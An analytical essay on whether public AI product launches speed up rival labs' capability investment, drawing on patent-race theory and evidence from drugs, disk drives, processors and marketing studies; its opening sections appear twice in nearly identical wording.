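# Do public AI product launches speed up competitors' investment in capabilities?

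## What it means for a launch to speed up a rival

A public AI launch speeds up a rival if it makes the rival invest more in capabilities than it otherwise would, or invest sooner. When one lab opens a new model to outside users, its rivals often release something of their own within weeks, or raise money, or announce a bigger data centre. Commentators tend to conclude that the launch caused these moves, and sometimes it may have. A launch is the date on which people outside a lab can first use a model or product, which may be months after the lab finished training it. Capability investment is the money, computing power and staff that go into making more capable models, as distinct from selling or serving existing ones. The frontier is the most capable models that exist at a given date, released or not.

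A lab that worries about the pace of AI development can hold a product back, launch it quietly or give it only to selected users. If rivals would have trained the same models on the same schedule anyway, the lab loses revenue without slowing development. But if the launch would have led rivals to do extra training runs, some of the harm would have fallen on people who had no say in it. Regulators face the same problem. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, August 2026) described a White House plan to vet frontier models before their wide release and a standards body that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed. Vetting postpones a launch but does not keep rivals from hearing that the model exists, so its effect on the pace of development depends on whether rivals react to the product's release or to news of the model.

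### Four responses and two timelines

Press reports use the word "racing" for at least four different things. A rival may release a model earlier than planned. It may spend more, mostly on chips and data centres, which take months or years to produce better models. It may hire more people. Or it may move existing staff from other projects, which can even hurt capabilities, because a lab that pulls researchers off long-term work to finish a chatbot looks busier but may be investing less in its next model.

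An earlier release and a faster research programme also differ in how long their effects last. Suppose Lab A launches a product in March of year 1. Lab B has a nearly finished model, B1, and plans two successors, each of which will be the best in existence when it appears.

| Lab B's release dates | If A never launches | Pull-forward | Lasting speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | September, year 1 | May, year 1 | September, year 1 |
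| B2 | September, year 2 | September, year 2 | June, year 2 |
| B3 | September, year 3 | September, year 3 | March, year 3 |

With pull-forward, B ships B1 four months early and changes nothing else. By the following autumn the world is where it would have been. In the lasting case B says nothing, orders more chips in April and releases B1 on the old date; the extra computing power shows only fifteen months after A's launch, and the gain then grows from three months to six. Anyone who judged by the weeks after the launch would get the two cases the wrong way round. (If B trails A by a year throughout, its faster programme narrows the gap and leaves the frontier alone, unless A reacts in turn.)

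Some commentators suspect that American labs keep trained models in reserve and release them when a competitor advances. If so, competitors' advances would pull many releases forward. Taboga (2026) notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that no public evidence confirms this suspicion.

### How a launch could reach a rival's budget

A launch can speed up a rival by showing that something works, if that knowledge is all the rival lacks. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* looked at how other developers came to build models like GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power, but they seem not to have realized how useful such models were or how predictably scaling improved them. A rival that responds to this kind of news should start a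 project soon afterward, using resources it already has and with no customers involved.

A rumour can also prompt a rival to act. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard rumours on 1 September 2026 that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous list of mathematics problems. They set an unreleased model to work on those still unsolved, and by 5 September it had a proof about the equations of fluid flow. The details of the rumour were wrong, as the outsiders had solved a related problem.

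Evidence that customers want a product tends to come later than evidence that it works. Cottier (2022) observed in *Drivers of Large Language Model Diffusion* that the surge of excitement about GPT-3 followed the demonstrations people posted after trying OpenAI's API, not the GPT-3 paper. If rivals respond to demand, they should invest after usage figures appear and put the money into similar products, and companies that had stayed out of the field should start investing too. Much of that money does not go to frontier research. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) reports a surge of new firms in China's cities after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, mostly small ones that build on AI.

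## What it means for a launch to speed up a rival

A public launch speeds up a rival AI lab if it makes that lab invest more in capabilities, or invest sooner, than it otherwise would. When one lab opens a new model to outside users, its rivals often release something of their own within weeks, raise money or announce a bigger data centre. Commentators tend to conclude that the launch caused these moves, and they may sometimes be right. A launch is the date on which people outside a lab can first use a model or product, which may be months after the lab finished training it. Capability investment is the money, computing power and staff that go into making more capable models, as distinct from selling or serving existing ones. The frontier is the most capable models that exist at a given date, including any their makers haven't released.

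A lab that worries about the pace of AI development can hold a product back, launch it quietly or give it only to selected users. If rivals would have trained the same models on the same schedule anyway, doing so costs the lab revenue without slowing development. If the launch would have prompted extra training runs elsewhere, some of the harm would have fallen on people who had no say in it. Regulators face the same problem. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, August 2026) described a White House plan to vet frontier models before their wide release and a standards body proposed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Vetting postpones a launch but does not keep rivals from hearing that the model exists, so its effect on the pace of development depends on whether rivals react to the product or to news of the model.

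### Four responses and two timelines

Press reports use the word "racing" for at least four different things. A rival may release a model earlier than planned. It may spend more, mostly on chips and data centres, which take months or years to produce better models. It may hire more people. Or it may move existing staff from other projects, which can even hurt capabilities, because a lab that pulls researchers off long-term work to finish a chatbot may be investing less in its next model, though it looks busier.

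An earlier release and a faster research programme also differ in how long their effects last. Suppose Lab A launches a product in March of year 1. Lab B has a nearly finished model, B1, and plans two successors, each of which will be the best model available when it is released.

| Lab B's release dates | If A never launches | Pull-forward | Lasting speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | September, year 1 | May, year 1 | September, year 1 |
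| B2 | September, year 2 | September, year 2 | June, year 2 |
| B3 | September, year 3 | September, year 3 | March, year 3 |

With pull-forward, B ships B1 four months early and changes nothing else. By that September the world is where it would have been. In the lasting case B orders more chips in April and releases B1 on the old date; the extra computing power shows only fifteen months after A's launch, and the gain then grows from three months to six. Anyone who judged by the weeks after the launch would get the two cases the wrong way round. (If B trails A by a year throughout, its faster programme narrows the gap and leaves the frontier alone, unless A reacts in turn.)

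Some commentators suspect that American labs keep trained models in reserve and release them when a competitor advances. If so, competitors' advances would pull many releases forward. Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that no public evidence confirms this suspicion.

### How a launch could reach a rival's budget

A launch can speed up a rival by showing that something works, if that knowledge is all the rival lacks. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* traced how other developers came to build models like GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power, but they seem not to have realized how useful such models were or how predictably scaling improved them. When a launch speeds up a rival in this way, we would expect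 the rival to start a project soon after the news, using resources it already had and without customers being involved.

This channel can operate without a launch. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the company's researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous list of open questions in mathematics. They had an unreleased model work on the open ones, and by 5 September it had produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow. The rumour was wrong in its details, because the outsiders had solved a related problem.

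News that customers want a product tends to come later than news that it works. Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of Large Language Model Diffusion*, observed that excitement about GPT-3 surged some time after the paper, when people posted demonstrations made with OpenAI's programming interface. If demand moves rivals, they should invest after seeing signs of heavy use, put the money into products of the same type, and include companies that had stayed out of the field. Much of that money never reaches frontier research. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) reports a surge of new firms after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but most of the surge came from small companies that build on AI.

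A launch can also take customers from a rival. The rival's response should then be strongest where the two labs sell to the same people, and it should start with prices and release dates, which a company can change quickly. Developers who give their models away lose attention instead. *Racing to Release* (2026) examined modified versions of open models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Later versions received less recognition, and so did versions released alongside many others, though the second result was less stable. This gives developers a good reason to publish early, but a much weaker reason to train a better model.

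A launch may lead investors to provide cheaper capital to the whole sector, including labs that lost no sales. If so, funding rounds and share prices would rise together, even at firms that do not compete with the launching lab. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found a similar pattern in share prices. Around 29 releases by leading developers, the shares most sensitive to AI beat the least sensitive by about 1.1 per cent over three days, compared with 0.3 per cent around 36 releases by other developers. Higher share prices do not by themselves increase training budgets, though, because management still has to decide to spend the cheaper capital on research.

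Once a product is on the market, competitors can imitate its features or train their own model on its answers (distillation). Taboga recounts Anthropic's accusation in February 2026 that three Chinese labs had drawn some 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts; the claims remain contested. A rival that copies a product should improve at the abilities the product displayed and stop somewhere near its level. Taboga also gives a reason to expect the imitator to fall short on long tasks. If it strays from the original's path with probability ε at each step, the chance that it strays at least once in T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^T. With a 1 per cent chance per step, that is 63 per cent over 100 steps, and the imitator does not learn from the copied answers how to recover.

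Know-how also spreads when people change jobs. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites direct evidence of "learning by hiring", in which firms gain technical knowledge by recruiting engineers from employers who have it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law do little to stop this because they do not cover general skill and experience. A successful launch shows rivals whose staff are worth recruiting. Evidence of this effect would be dated job changes followed, some months later, by progress in the movers' speciality. But researchers change labs often, so it is hard to tie a particular move to a particular launch.

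All of this assumes that the rival thinks it can still catch up. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a lab that learns of a competitor's progress and either keeps its planned pace or accelerates. Accelerating is worthwhile while the market is still contestable, but Ding notes that the same news discourages investment if the competitor's lead is insurmountable. Older race theory also allows for both responses. A firm that falls behind may invest more to escape or, as *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts it, less "because the prize has shrunk". Signs of discouragement would include abandoned training runs or a retreat into a niche. Companies seldom announce such things, so a count of visible responses will probably overstate the average effect on rivals' investment.

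### Why "B followed A" proves little

Frontier releases are now so frequent that nearly every one comes soon after another. In the data from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, the leading developer's median frontier release came one week after a rival's. Short gaps can occur even when a lab ignores its competitors. If those competitors release frontier models at random, one every three weeks on average, half of the lab's launches will still fall within about two weeks after a rival's. Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?* that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other in September 2026. A few hours is too little time to build a model, so at most one of them changed its release date in response to the other.

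Labs also buy chips from the same suppliers, read the same papers and raise money in the same markets, so a new generation of chips can lead several labs to build larger models at about the same time without any of them reacting to another. Projects take long enough that a model released three months after a rival's launch was very likely under way before that launch. People cite the cases they remember, in which a famous launch came before a visible rush by rivals, but the average effect of a launch should also count the launches that drew no response.

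What one would like to know is B's investment after the launch minus B's investment in a world where the launch did not happen, or happened later or more quietly. Nobody observes that other world, the counterfactual, and every estimate needs a stand-in for it. An event study builds one from the past. For share prices, MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, defines the abnormal return as

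AR = R − E(R | X),

where R is a share's actual return around the event and E(R | X) is the return one would have expected without it, given for instance how the whole market moved (X). The analyst estimates the usual relation between share and market over an earlier period, such as the preceding 120 days, and leaves the event days out so that they cannot distort it.

Event studies need daily prices and many firms to detect small effects reliably. MacKinlay calculates that a test on 50 shares detects a 1 per cent effect 94 per cent of the time with daily data, 35 per cent with weekly data and 12 per cent with monthly data. Companies disclose training budgets quarterly, if at all, and there are only a handful of frontier labs. MacKinlay adds that event studies work less well when the date is unclear or people partly expected the event, as is true of most AI launches. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab,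 released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, in the middle of an earnings season. Taboga calls the start and end dates used to measure such price changes somewhat arbitrary, and declines to interpret the changes as effects of the release.

*An Introductory Guide to Event Study Models* (Miller 2023) recommends treating the periods before an event as a kind of placebo test, since an "effect" that appears before the event is a warning. Passing this test is not enough because something else may change at the same time as the event, as the econometrician Roth cautions. A comparison group guards against that. For example, *AI as "Co-founder"* compared parts of the same city with and without a history of AI patents. Frontier labs have no similar comparison group, since they all hear of a launch on the same day.

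### Four tests for a claimed response

Most of the evidence therefore comes from individual cases, and four tests help to sort them.

*Was the rival's plan already in place?* Ding insists that before calling a competitor's move acceleration, one must compare its date with the computing and release schedules that already existed. A launch may also add momentum to work already under way. Geoffrey Irving, who joined DeepMind from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues at DeepMind began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Accounts of the Navier–Stokes effort conflict. OpenAI dates the effort to the rumour, but also credits a jump in its model's performance. Tristan Buckmaster, one of the outside mathematicians, says in Scientific American that OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem, and alleges that it redirected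 the team after hearing of his work.

Evidence that a launch sped up a rival should include a change that can be dated, such as a chip order, a reorganisation, or a release that a lab moved from a known date. An executive's remark that competition is fierce would not count, since it was probably just as true the month before. The launch must also have come early enough to cause the change. A data centre that opens two months after a launch can't be a result of it, because data centres take longer than that to build.

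It takes a year or more to tell whether the change lasted. Budgets in the industry were already rising, so growth alone doesn't show that it did. The growth has to be compared with what the lab had planned before the launch.

To judge whether another launch would soon have had the same effect as GPT-3, Cottier asked when the field would have expected such a model. The average trend in training compute pointed to June 2022, two years after GPT-3 appeared. Allowing for large projects, which often use ten times the trend's compute, gave July 2020, only two months after. A researcher's offhand remark that GPT-3 had pushed other labs "about a year earlier" implied May 2021. Cottier weighted these dates at 30, 50 and 20 per cent and arrived at 11 months after GPT-3, with a 90 per cent range of 5 to 17. The result depends heavily on the trend estimate, which Cottier suspected was too late. Without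 it, the weighted average drops to about five months. Cottier's best guess is that knowing of GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on scaling by six months, with a range of 1 to 18. This estimate does not separate the effect of inside knowledge from that of publication or hype.

The same disagreement arose over ChatGPT. One commenter on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, a January 2023 post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to something like $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. Christiano objected that people had underrated language models and would have realized this soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He preferred to ask about "moving how many dollars of investment how far forward in time". He guessed that advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later without the ChatGPT release. The commenter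 guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into frontier research, and partly because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much harder to stop.

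## Patent races: theory and evidence from drugs, disk drives and chips

Christiano and his commenter disagreed about how much ChatGPT had sped things up, but both assumed that it had. Economists who study research races are less sure of the direction of such effects. In some of their models, a firm invests more when a rival speeds up, and the two firms' investments are called strategic complements. In others, the firm invests less, and the investments are called strategic substitutes. The result can depend on when firms have to pay for their research.

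### When the bill runs until somebody wins

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) models firms competing for a prize, such as a patent, that goes entirely to whichever firm makes a discovery first. Each firm picks a discovery rate h, its chance of making the discovery per unit of time. At a rate of 0.5 a year, a firm working alone would wait two years on average. A higher rate costs more, and the firm keeps paying until somebody wins. Lee and Wilde leave the cost formula general and add a fixed entry fee. A simple version drops the fee and sets the running cost at h²/2, so each increase in speed costs more than the last.

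Let V be the value of the prize, r the discount rate and H the rivals' total discovery rate. While the race is open, the firm expects to gain Vh and spends h²/2 per unit of time. The race is still open at time t with probability e^(−(h+H)t), and the firm discounts money at that date by e^(−rt). Adding up over all future dates gives the firm's expected value:

π = (Vh − h²/2) / (r + h + H)

To find the best h, write A for r + H and set the derivative to zero:

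(V − h)(A + h) − (Vh − h²/2) = 0

This simplifies to h² + 2Ah − 2VA = 0, and the positive root is

h = −A + √(A² + 2VA).

With V = 1 and r = 0.05, a firm with no rivals chooses a rate of 0.27. It chooses 0.53 if its rivals have a total rate of 0.25, and 0.63 if they have 0.5. In this model, a firm always raises its rate when its rivals raise theirs, though the response gets weaker as H grows. The firm's running cost is more than five times as high in the third case as in the first.

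Rewriting the condition for the best h as h = V − π shows why. The left side is the cost of a little more speed. The right side is what the firm gains by making the discovery now, which is the prize minus the value of still being in the race. A lone firm can take its time, because slow research is cheap and nobody else will claim the prize. A rival makes waiting less attractive. As H goes from 0 to 0.5, the value of being in the race drops from 0.73 to 0.37, so the firm spends more and expects to earn less. If two identical firms compete, each settles on a rate of 0.68. The expected wait for a discovery is then about nine months, compared with 3.7 years for a lone firm.

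A product launch could raise a firm's estimate of H, if it shows that a competitor is working faster than expected, or of V, if it shows that customers will pay more than expected. With H at 0.25, raising the prize V from 1 to 1.5 lifts the firm's rate from 0.53 to 0.69, a bigger increase than doubling H produces. For any given pace of its rivals, a firm that learns of a bigger prize will invest more, whichever way it pays for research, but its reaction to a faster rival is much less certain.

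### When the bill comes first

In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), the paper that Lee and Wilde set out to revise, each firm buys its discovery rate with one payment at the start. With the same cost formula, the firm's expected value becomes

π = Vh / (r + h + H) − h²/2,

and its best choice satisfies

VA / (A + h)² = h.

The left side is now the benefit of a little more speed. It rises with A while A is smaller than h and falls once A is larger. A firm that is faster than its rivals combined therefore responds to a threat by speeding up, since it would otherwise lose a prize it expected to win. A firm whose rivals are faster has less reason to speed up, because the extra speed will probably be wasted and the firm has to pay for it either way. In Lee and Wilde's version, the firm at least stops paying once a rival wins.

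| Rivals' total rate H | Firm's rate if it pays as it goes | Firm's rate if it pays up front |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.35 |

(V = 1 and r = 0.05 throughout. The two kinds of cost are in different units, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.)

The right-hand column peaks at H = 0.45, just before r + H exceeds h. With two or more identical firms, the rivals' total rate is never below the firm's own, so the response in Loury's model is always negative. Adding a firm still brings the discovery forward, even though each existing firm cuts its research. If a third firm joins two identical ones, each of the original two slows from about 0.50 to 0.47, but the industry's combined rate rises from 1.0 to 1.4.

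A single large training run looks more like Loury's race. A lab has to commit to chips, buildings and power well before the model exists, and it owes most of that money whether or not a rival gets there first. Salaries, small experiments and short-term cloud rental are more like Lee and Wilde's running cost, because the lab can cut them when it learns that it has lost. So a lab that hears of a faster competitor could sensibly hire more researchers while postponing its next data centre. But the likeness to Loury only goes so far. A drug company that loses a patent race may be left with a worthless compound, whereas a beaten lab can still use its chips to serve customers or to train the next model. Over a programme of many runs, with a decision after each about whether to go on, Lee and Wilde's assumption seems the better one. (Neither model allows for the chance that the discovery itself causes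 a disaster, which some race models of AI add.)

### Leads and good news

In both models a firm's chance of success depends only on its current effort, so no firm can be ahead. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) make it depend on past research too. In one of their examples, two firms each need a fixed number of steps to finish. In each period a firm can stop, take one step, or take two at more than double the cost of one. It sees what its rival did only after the period ends.

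Suppose the prize is worth 10, and in each period a firm can take one step at a cost of 1 or sprint two steps at a cost of 3. The leader has one step to go and the follower has two. If the leader takes a single step, a follower who sprints will tie and have an even chance of the prize. If the leader also sprints, the follower spends 3 and wins nothing. Each firm does worse if its rival can predict its move, so in equilibrium both randomize. The leader sprints 40 per cent of the time, while the follower sprints 40 per cent of the time and gives up the other 60 per cent. A follower two or more steps behind always gives up, and the leader then takes one step at a time. When the firms are level and close to the finish, both sprint.

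As in Ding's model, news of a competitor's progress should spur rivals that can still catch up and discourage those that can't. Once the discouraged rivals drop out, even the leader has less reason to hurry. The follower's hope in the example depends on the delay before the leader sees its progress. Fudenberg and colleagues show that as this delay shrinks, any lead becomes enough to drive the follower out.

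Chance can also keep a laggard in the race. Harris and Vickers (1987) studied races with several stages, each lasting a random length of time. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) reports that they found firms try hardest when they are close together. This finding probably applies to AI better than the prediction that a firm two steps behind will quit, because AI labs have no agreed finish line and a lab with the second- or fifth-best model can still sell it, often at a lower price. A laggard may stop trying to build the best model and still spend heavily on a good one.

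All of these models assume that the firms know the discovery is possible. Choi (1991) dropped that assumption for the first stage of a two-stage race, so a rival's success brings bad news and good news together. The rival is ahead, but the problem is evidently solvable. Song and Zhao give the formula by which a firm should update its belief while neither side has announced anything. Suppose both firms start by thinking there is an even chance that an approach can work, and that if it can, each of them will succeed at a rate of 0.5 a year. If both would announce a success at once, then after two years of silence the chance that the approach works has fallen to

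0.5e^(−2) / (0.5e^(−2) + 0.5) ≈ 12 per cent.

When either firm announces success, the estimated chance that the project is feasible rises to 100 per cent. A firm that was about to drop the project then has good reason to continue, even if its rival says nothing about customers or sales. DeepMind and Google seem to have got this kind of news from GPT-3.

In Choi's model, firms can't hide a success. In Song and Zhao's, they can, and a firm that solves the first stage early discloses the solution and takes the credit, while one that solves it later keeps quiet, hoping its rival will soon get discouraged and drop out. This secrecy slows the rival because it keeps believing that the problem is too hard. An AI lab could in principle slow its competitors the same way by keeping a new method secret, although leaks and published research make that hard.

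### Do firms match their rivals' research budgets?

Economics textbooks often illustrate races with two drug companies pursuing the same patent. In *Racing To Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) checked whether drug companies behave that way. Ten large American and European firms gave them confidential records of spending and results for each research programme, covering more than 17 years. Each programme was narrow, such as the search for one class of blood-pressure drug.

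Cockburn later described the study in *Risk and Return* (1999), a volume from the Office of Health Economics. One of his examples is the ACE inhibitors, which lower blood pressure. Squibb patented captopril in 1977, and at least eleven other drugs of the class followed, most of them with much the same effects. The other companies may have been reacting to Squibb, or they may all have read the same scientific papers. To tell these explanations apart, Cockburn and Henderson looked up the 100 most cited life-science papers of each year and treated the relevant ones as news that would reach every firm.

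The weak link between a firm's spending and its rivals' spending did not persist once they allowed for shared news of this kind. Neither year-to-year changes in spending nor a measure of unexpected spending was correlated across firms. Earlier studies had found such correlations in less detailed data. By far the best predictor of a programme's budget was its budget the year before. The firm's own sales in that class of drugs also had a small effect.

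A firm whose competitors were 10 per cent more productive than average, measured in important patents per research dollar, was itself about 2 per cent more productive. Competitors' success seems to have helped, presumably because firms learned from each other's discoveries, whereas in a race for a single prize one would expect it to leave less to find. If AI launches work in the same way, they could help competitors' researchers make faster progress on the same budget, and a study of capital spending would miss the effect.

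The null result on budgets is harder to apply to AI. Drug companies fund research programmes smoothly over three to five years and seldom start or close one because of a single event, whereas AI budgets have grown so fast that last year's figure is a poor guide to this year's. The sample is also small, at ten firms, and the study covers the search for promising compounds, not the clinical trials that follow. Cockburn raises the possibility that some firms sped up when a rival did while others that were too far behind gave up, leaving an average close to zero. Cockburn and Henderson say that their results do not rule out strategic behaviour, but the results are evidence against the simplest explanation, in which each firm matches its rivals' spending.

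Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, studied how one company's research affects others, using data on American companies across many industries. Two companies can be close because they sell similar products or because they work on similar technology, and these should have opposite effects. Research by a competitor in the same market takes customers away, which economists call business stealing. Research by a company that uses the same technology produces ideas others can borrow. The study measured the first kind of closeness by comparing the markets companies sold in, and the second by comparing the technologies they patented. It also used changes in federal and state tax breaks for research, which shift a company's research spending for reasons that have little to do with the prospects of the companies close to it.

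Firms gained more from their rivals' ideas than they lost in customers to those rivals. Bloom and his co-authors estimated that the return to society from research is at least twice the return to the firm that pays for it. They also found some signs that firms spend more on research when their product-market rivals do, which would make the investments complements, but this evidence is weaker than their evidence on spillovers. It also concerns whole companies, where it is harder than in a single drug programme to rule out that rivals were responding to the same opportunities.

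Frontier AI labs sell to the same customers and use nearly the same methods, so a launch by one should both hurt the others' sales and help their research. The tax-credit method does not help much here because the labs are mostly in the same few places and face similar tax rules.

### Leaders, followers and newcomers

The disk drive industry offers a way to study differences between firms that averages can hide. Between 1971 and 1988, a typical drive maker faced about 25 competitors, and everyone could see who was ahead because a drive's storage density is easy to measure. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, used density to compare each firm's drives with the best on the market. He recorded whether the firm brought out a denser drive, how big the improvement was and how long it took.

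Followers innovated more on all three measures. The most active were mid-ranked firms, whose drives were about 25 to 74 per cent as dense as the industry's best. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers, and where many new firms were entering. Lerner takes this as evidence of strategic behaviour, since a firm in either situation has less reason to watch a particular rival.

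The pattern fits a theory by Reinganum (1983), in which a leader that improves its product mostly replaces its own sales, while a follower that overtakes it wins new ones. But the pattern would also appear if catching up were easier than going first, because the follower knows which design works and can hire people who have built it. Which explanation is right matters for AI, because followers that are only catching up do not advance the frontier.

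*Is AI like disk drives*, an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses whether Lerner's pattern applies to AI. It tentatively concludes that labs slightly behind the leader will race it closely and labs far behind will tend to give up, though there is no good way to say where the boundary lies. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion and colleagues, 2005) points in a similar direction. It compared profit margins in British industries from the 1970s to the 1990s with patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. It treated thin margins as a sign of strong competition and found that innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell.

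Their explanation is that when firms are level, stronger competition makes getting ahead more valuable. When one firm trails badly, stronger competition shrinks the profit it could make by catching up, so it tries less. The curve bends because strong competition changes how common each situation is. Profit margins are very different from product launches, but *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* (2009), a later study by some of the same economists, examined a closer parallel, the entry of foreign firms into British industries. After foreign firms entered, existing firms tended to innovate more in technologically advanced industries but not in backward ones, where they sometimes innovated less. If AI labs behave similarly, a launch should draw the strongest response from the two or three companies nearest the frontier.

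Companies that already sell something else face a further complication. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied the switch from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch disk drives. New firms were much quicker to make the smaller drive than firms already selling the larger one. Igami wrote down a game with profits, costs and expectations for each kind of firm, and chose the costs that best reproduced what the firms had done. One can then change the rules and see how the firms would behave. (Researchers have since estimated a game of release dates for AI models.)

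Established firms had a lower estimated cost of adopting the new drive than newcomers did, so clumsiness probably does not explain their delay. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) describes two of Igami's experiments. In the first, he split each established firm into two independent companies, so that the one deciding whether to adopt the new drive had no old sales to protect. The gap in adoption between established firms and newcomers shrank by 57 per cent. In the second, he had established firms ignore the fact that moving early discourages newcomers, and 38 per cent fewer of them ended up making the new drive. The wish to protect old sales was stronger than the wish to discourage newcomers. A company with a profitable product that a chatbot might replace would have the same reason to hold a chatbot back, until someone else's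 launch puts those sales at risk anyway.

The 38 per cent makes the effect of a launch harder to measure, because these firms moved early in expectation of competitors. A comparison of spending before and after the launch date would count that investment in the "before" period and understate the effect. Aguirregabiria and colleagues add that this kind of experiment is difficult, because it is hard to give firms coherent beliefs after assuming away part of their reasoning.

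### Intel with and without AMD

Even if firms respond to each other, the technology may not advance faster as a result. For most of the period from 1993 to 2004, Intel and AMD were the only two serious makers of processors for personal computers. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) estimated a game-theoretic model of competition between the two firms, then simulated the market without AMD.

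Without competition from AMD, Intel would have improved its processors slightly faster. Aguirregabiria and colleagues report that growth in the quality of the best chip rises from 59.9 to 62.4 per cent in the simulation, an increase of 4.2 per cent. But prices rise by $102, or 70 per cent, and Goettler and Gordon calculate that consumers would have been $12 billion a year worse off despite the faster innovation.

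This happens because processors last for years. Once most people own a computer, a monopolist competes mainly with the chips it has already sold them, so it has to make much better ones to sell more. Without a rival to undercut it, the monopolist also keeps more of the value of each improvement. But reducing competition speeds up innovation only up to a point. When Goettler and Gordon varied the share of the market that was exclusive to Intel in their model, innovation was fastest at about half.

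Without AMD, research investment in the model more than doubled, rising by $1.2 billion a quarter, but the pace of progress rose by only that 4.2 per cent. This is because additional research has diminishing returns in the model, and because AMD's own contribution, which was large for its cost, is lost. AMD kept up with Intel on a much smaller research budget, so the model estimates that its investment was nearly twice as effective. Improvement is also easier in the model for whichever firm is behind, so a leader's advance lowers the cost of the follower's next step, much as a launched AI model gives competitors something to study and copy. These estimates do not support the assumption that a jump in AI capital spending means an equal jump in the pace of progress.

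The sign of the result depends on the market, and the AI market looks quite different. If most sales had gone to first-time buyers rather than people replacing an old computer, the monopolist would have innovated less than the two competitors did. Goettler and Gordon also found that competition speeds up innovation when the market is growing fast, or when customers care a great deal about quality and little about price. AI labs sell subscriptions and metered use, so their new models compete with few products that customers already own, and new customers have been arriving quickly. Many people who use AI for difficult work will pay for the best model. These conditions make it more likely that competition speeds up AI progress, although customers who switch to a cheaper model as soon as it is good enough make it less likely.

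Studies of other industries don't establish whether AI launches speed up competitors' investment. Hashmi and Van Biesebroeck (2016) estimated a simplified model of car manufacturing in which adding a competitor lowered the rate of innovation, and adding a better one lowered it more. Aguirregabiria and colleagues call it "quite tricky" to extend such results to new industries, because so much depends on each industry's details. The changes simulated in these studies are also much larger than the one a lab considers. Goettler and Gordon removed a company from their model for more than a decade, whereas a lab usually chooses between launching this spring and next autumn, with the same competitors either way.

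## How firms respond to rivals' product launches in other industries

Marketing researchers have studied how established firms respond when a competitor launches a new product, which is closer to the choice an AI lab faces. A firm can change how it sells its existing products, usually by lowering prices or advertising more. It can also release or improve a product, or spend more on research into products that don't exist yet. A firm can cut a price in a day and restore it a week later, while a new product takes months unless it was nearly ready. Only extra research spending counts as capability investment, but most marketing studies cover prices, advertising and products because outsiders can see them.

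### How often rivals react

In *Marketing Mix Reactions to Entry*, Robinson (1988) studied 115 businesses that entered markets with only a few sellers. Over the first two years, the existing firms usually either did not respond or changed only one of four things: their products, distribution, marketing spending or prices. They very rarely changed all four.

Reactions sound more common in *The Impact of New Product Launch Strategies on Competitive Reaction in Industrial Markets* (Debruyne, Griffin and colleagues, 2002), where competitors reacted to two thirds of launches. The results are compatible, because an entrant that faced a single reaction counts towards the two thirds. Debruyne and colleagues also found that the launching firm's strategy affected how competitors reacted, so a firm has some control over the response. But simple counts like these probably include some moves that competitors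 would have made anyway.

Steenkamp, Nijs and colleagues (2005), in *Competitive Reactions to Advertising and Promotion Attacks*, used forecasts to estimate how brands respond to their rivals' promotions and advertising. They used four years of weekly data on the top brands in more than 400 categories of Dutch consumer goods. For each pair of brands, they forecast the defender's prices, advertising and sales from past data, then forecast them again, taking account of an unexpected price promotion or burst of advertising by the attacker. The difference between the two forecasts is the estimated response. This method needs a long record of similar actions, which AI labs do not have.

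The most common response was to do nothing. The team's working paper, *Competitive Reactions and the Cross-Sales Effects of Advertising and Promotion* (2002), gives the shares:

| Attacker's action | No change in defender's promotions (per cent) | No change in defender's advertising (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Price promotion | 53.7 | 85.1 |
| Advertising | 68.3 | 82.5 |

After a rival's price promotion, 30.4 per cent of defenders promoted more and 15.9 per cent promoted less, so some reactions were not retaliation. Doing nothing was often sensible, since 60.4 per cent of promotions had no measurable effect on the defender's sales, and about half of the rest increased them. When an attack reduced the defender's sales, only 17 per cent of retaliations raised them.

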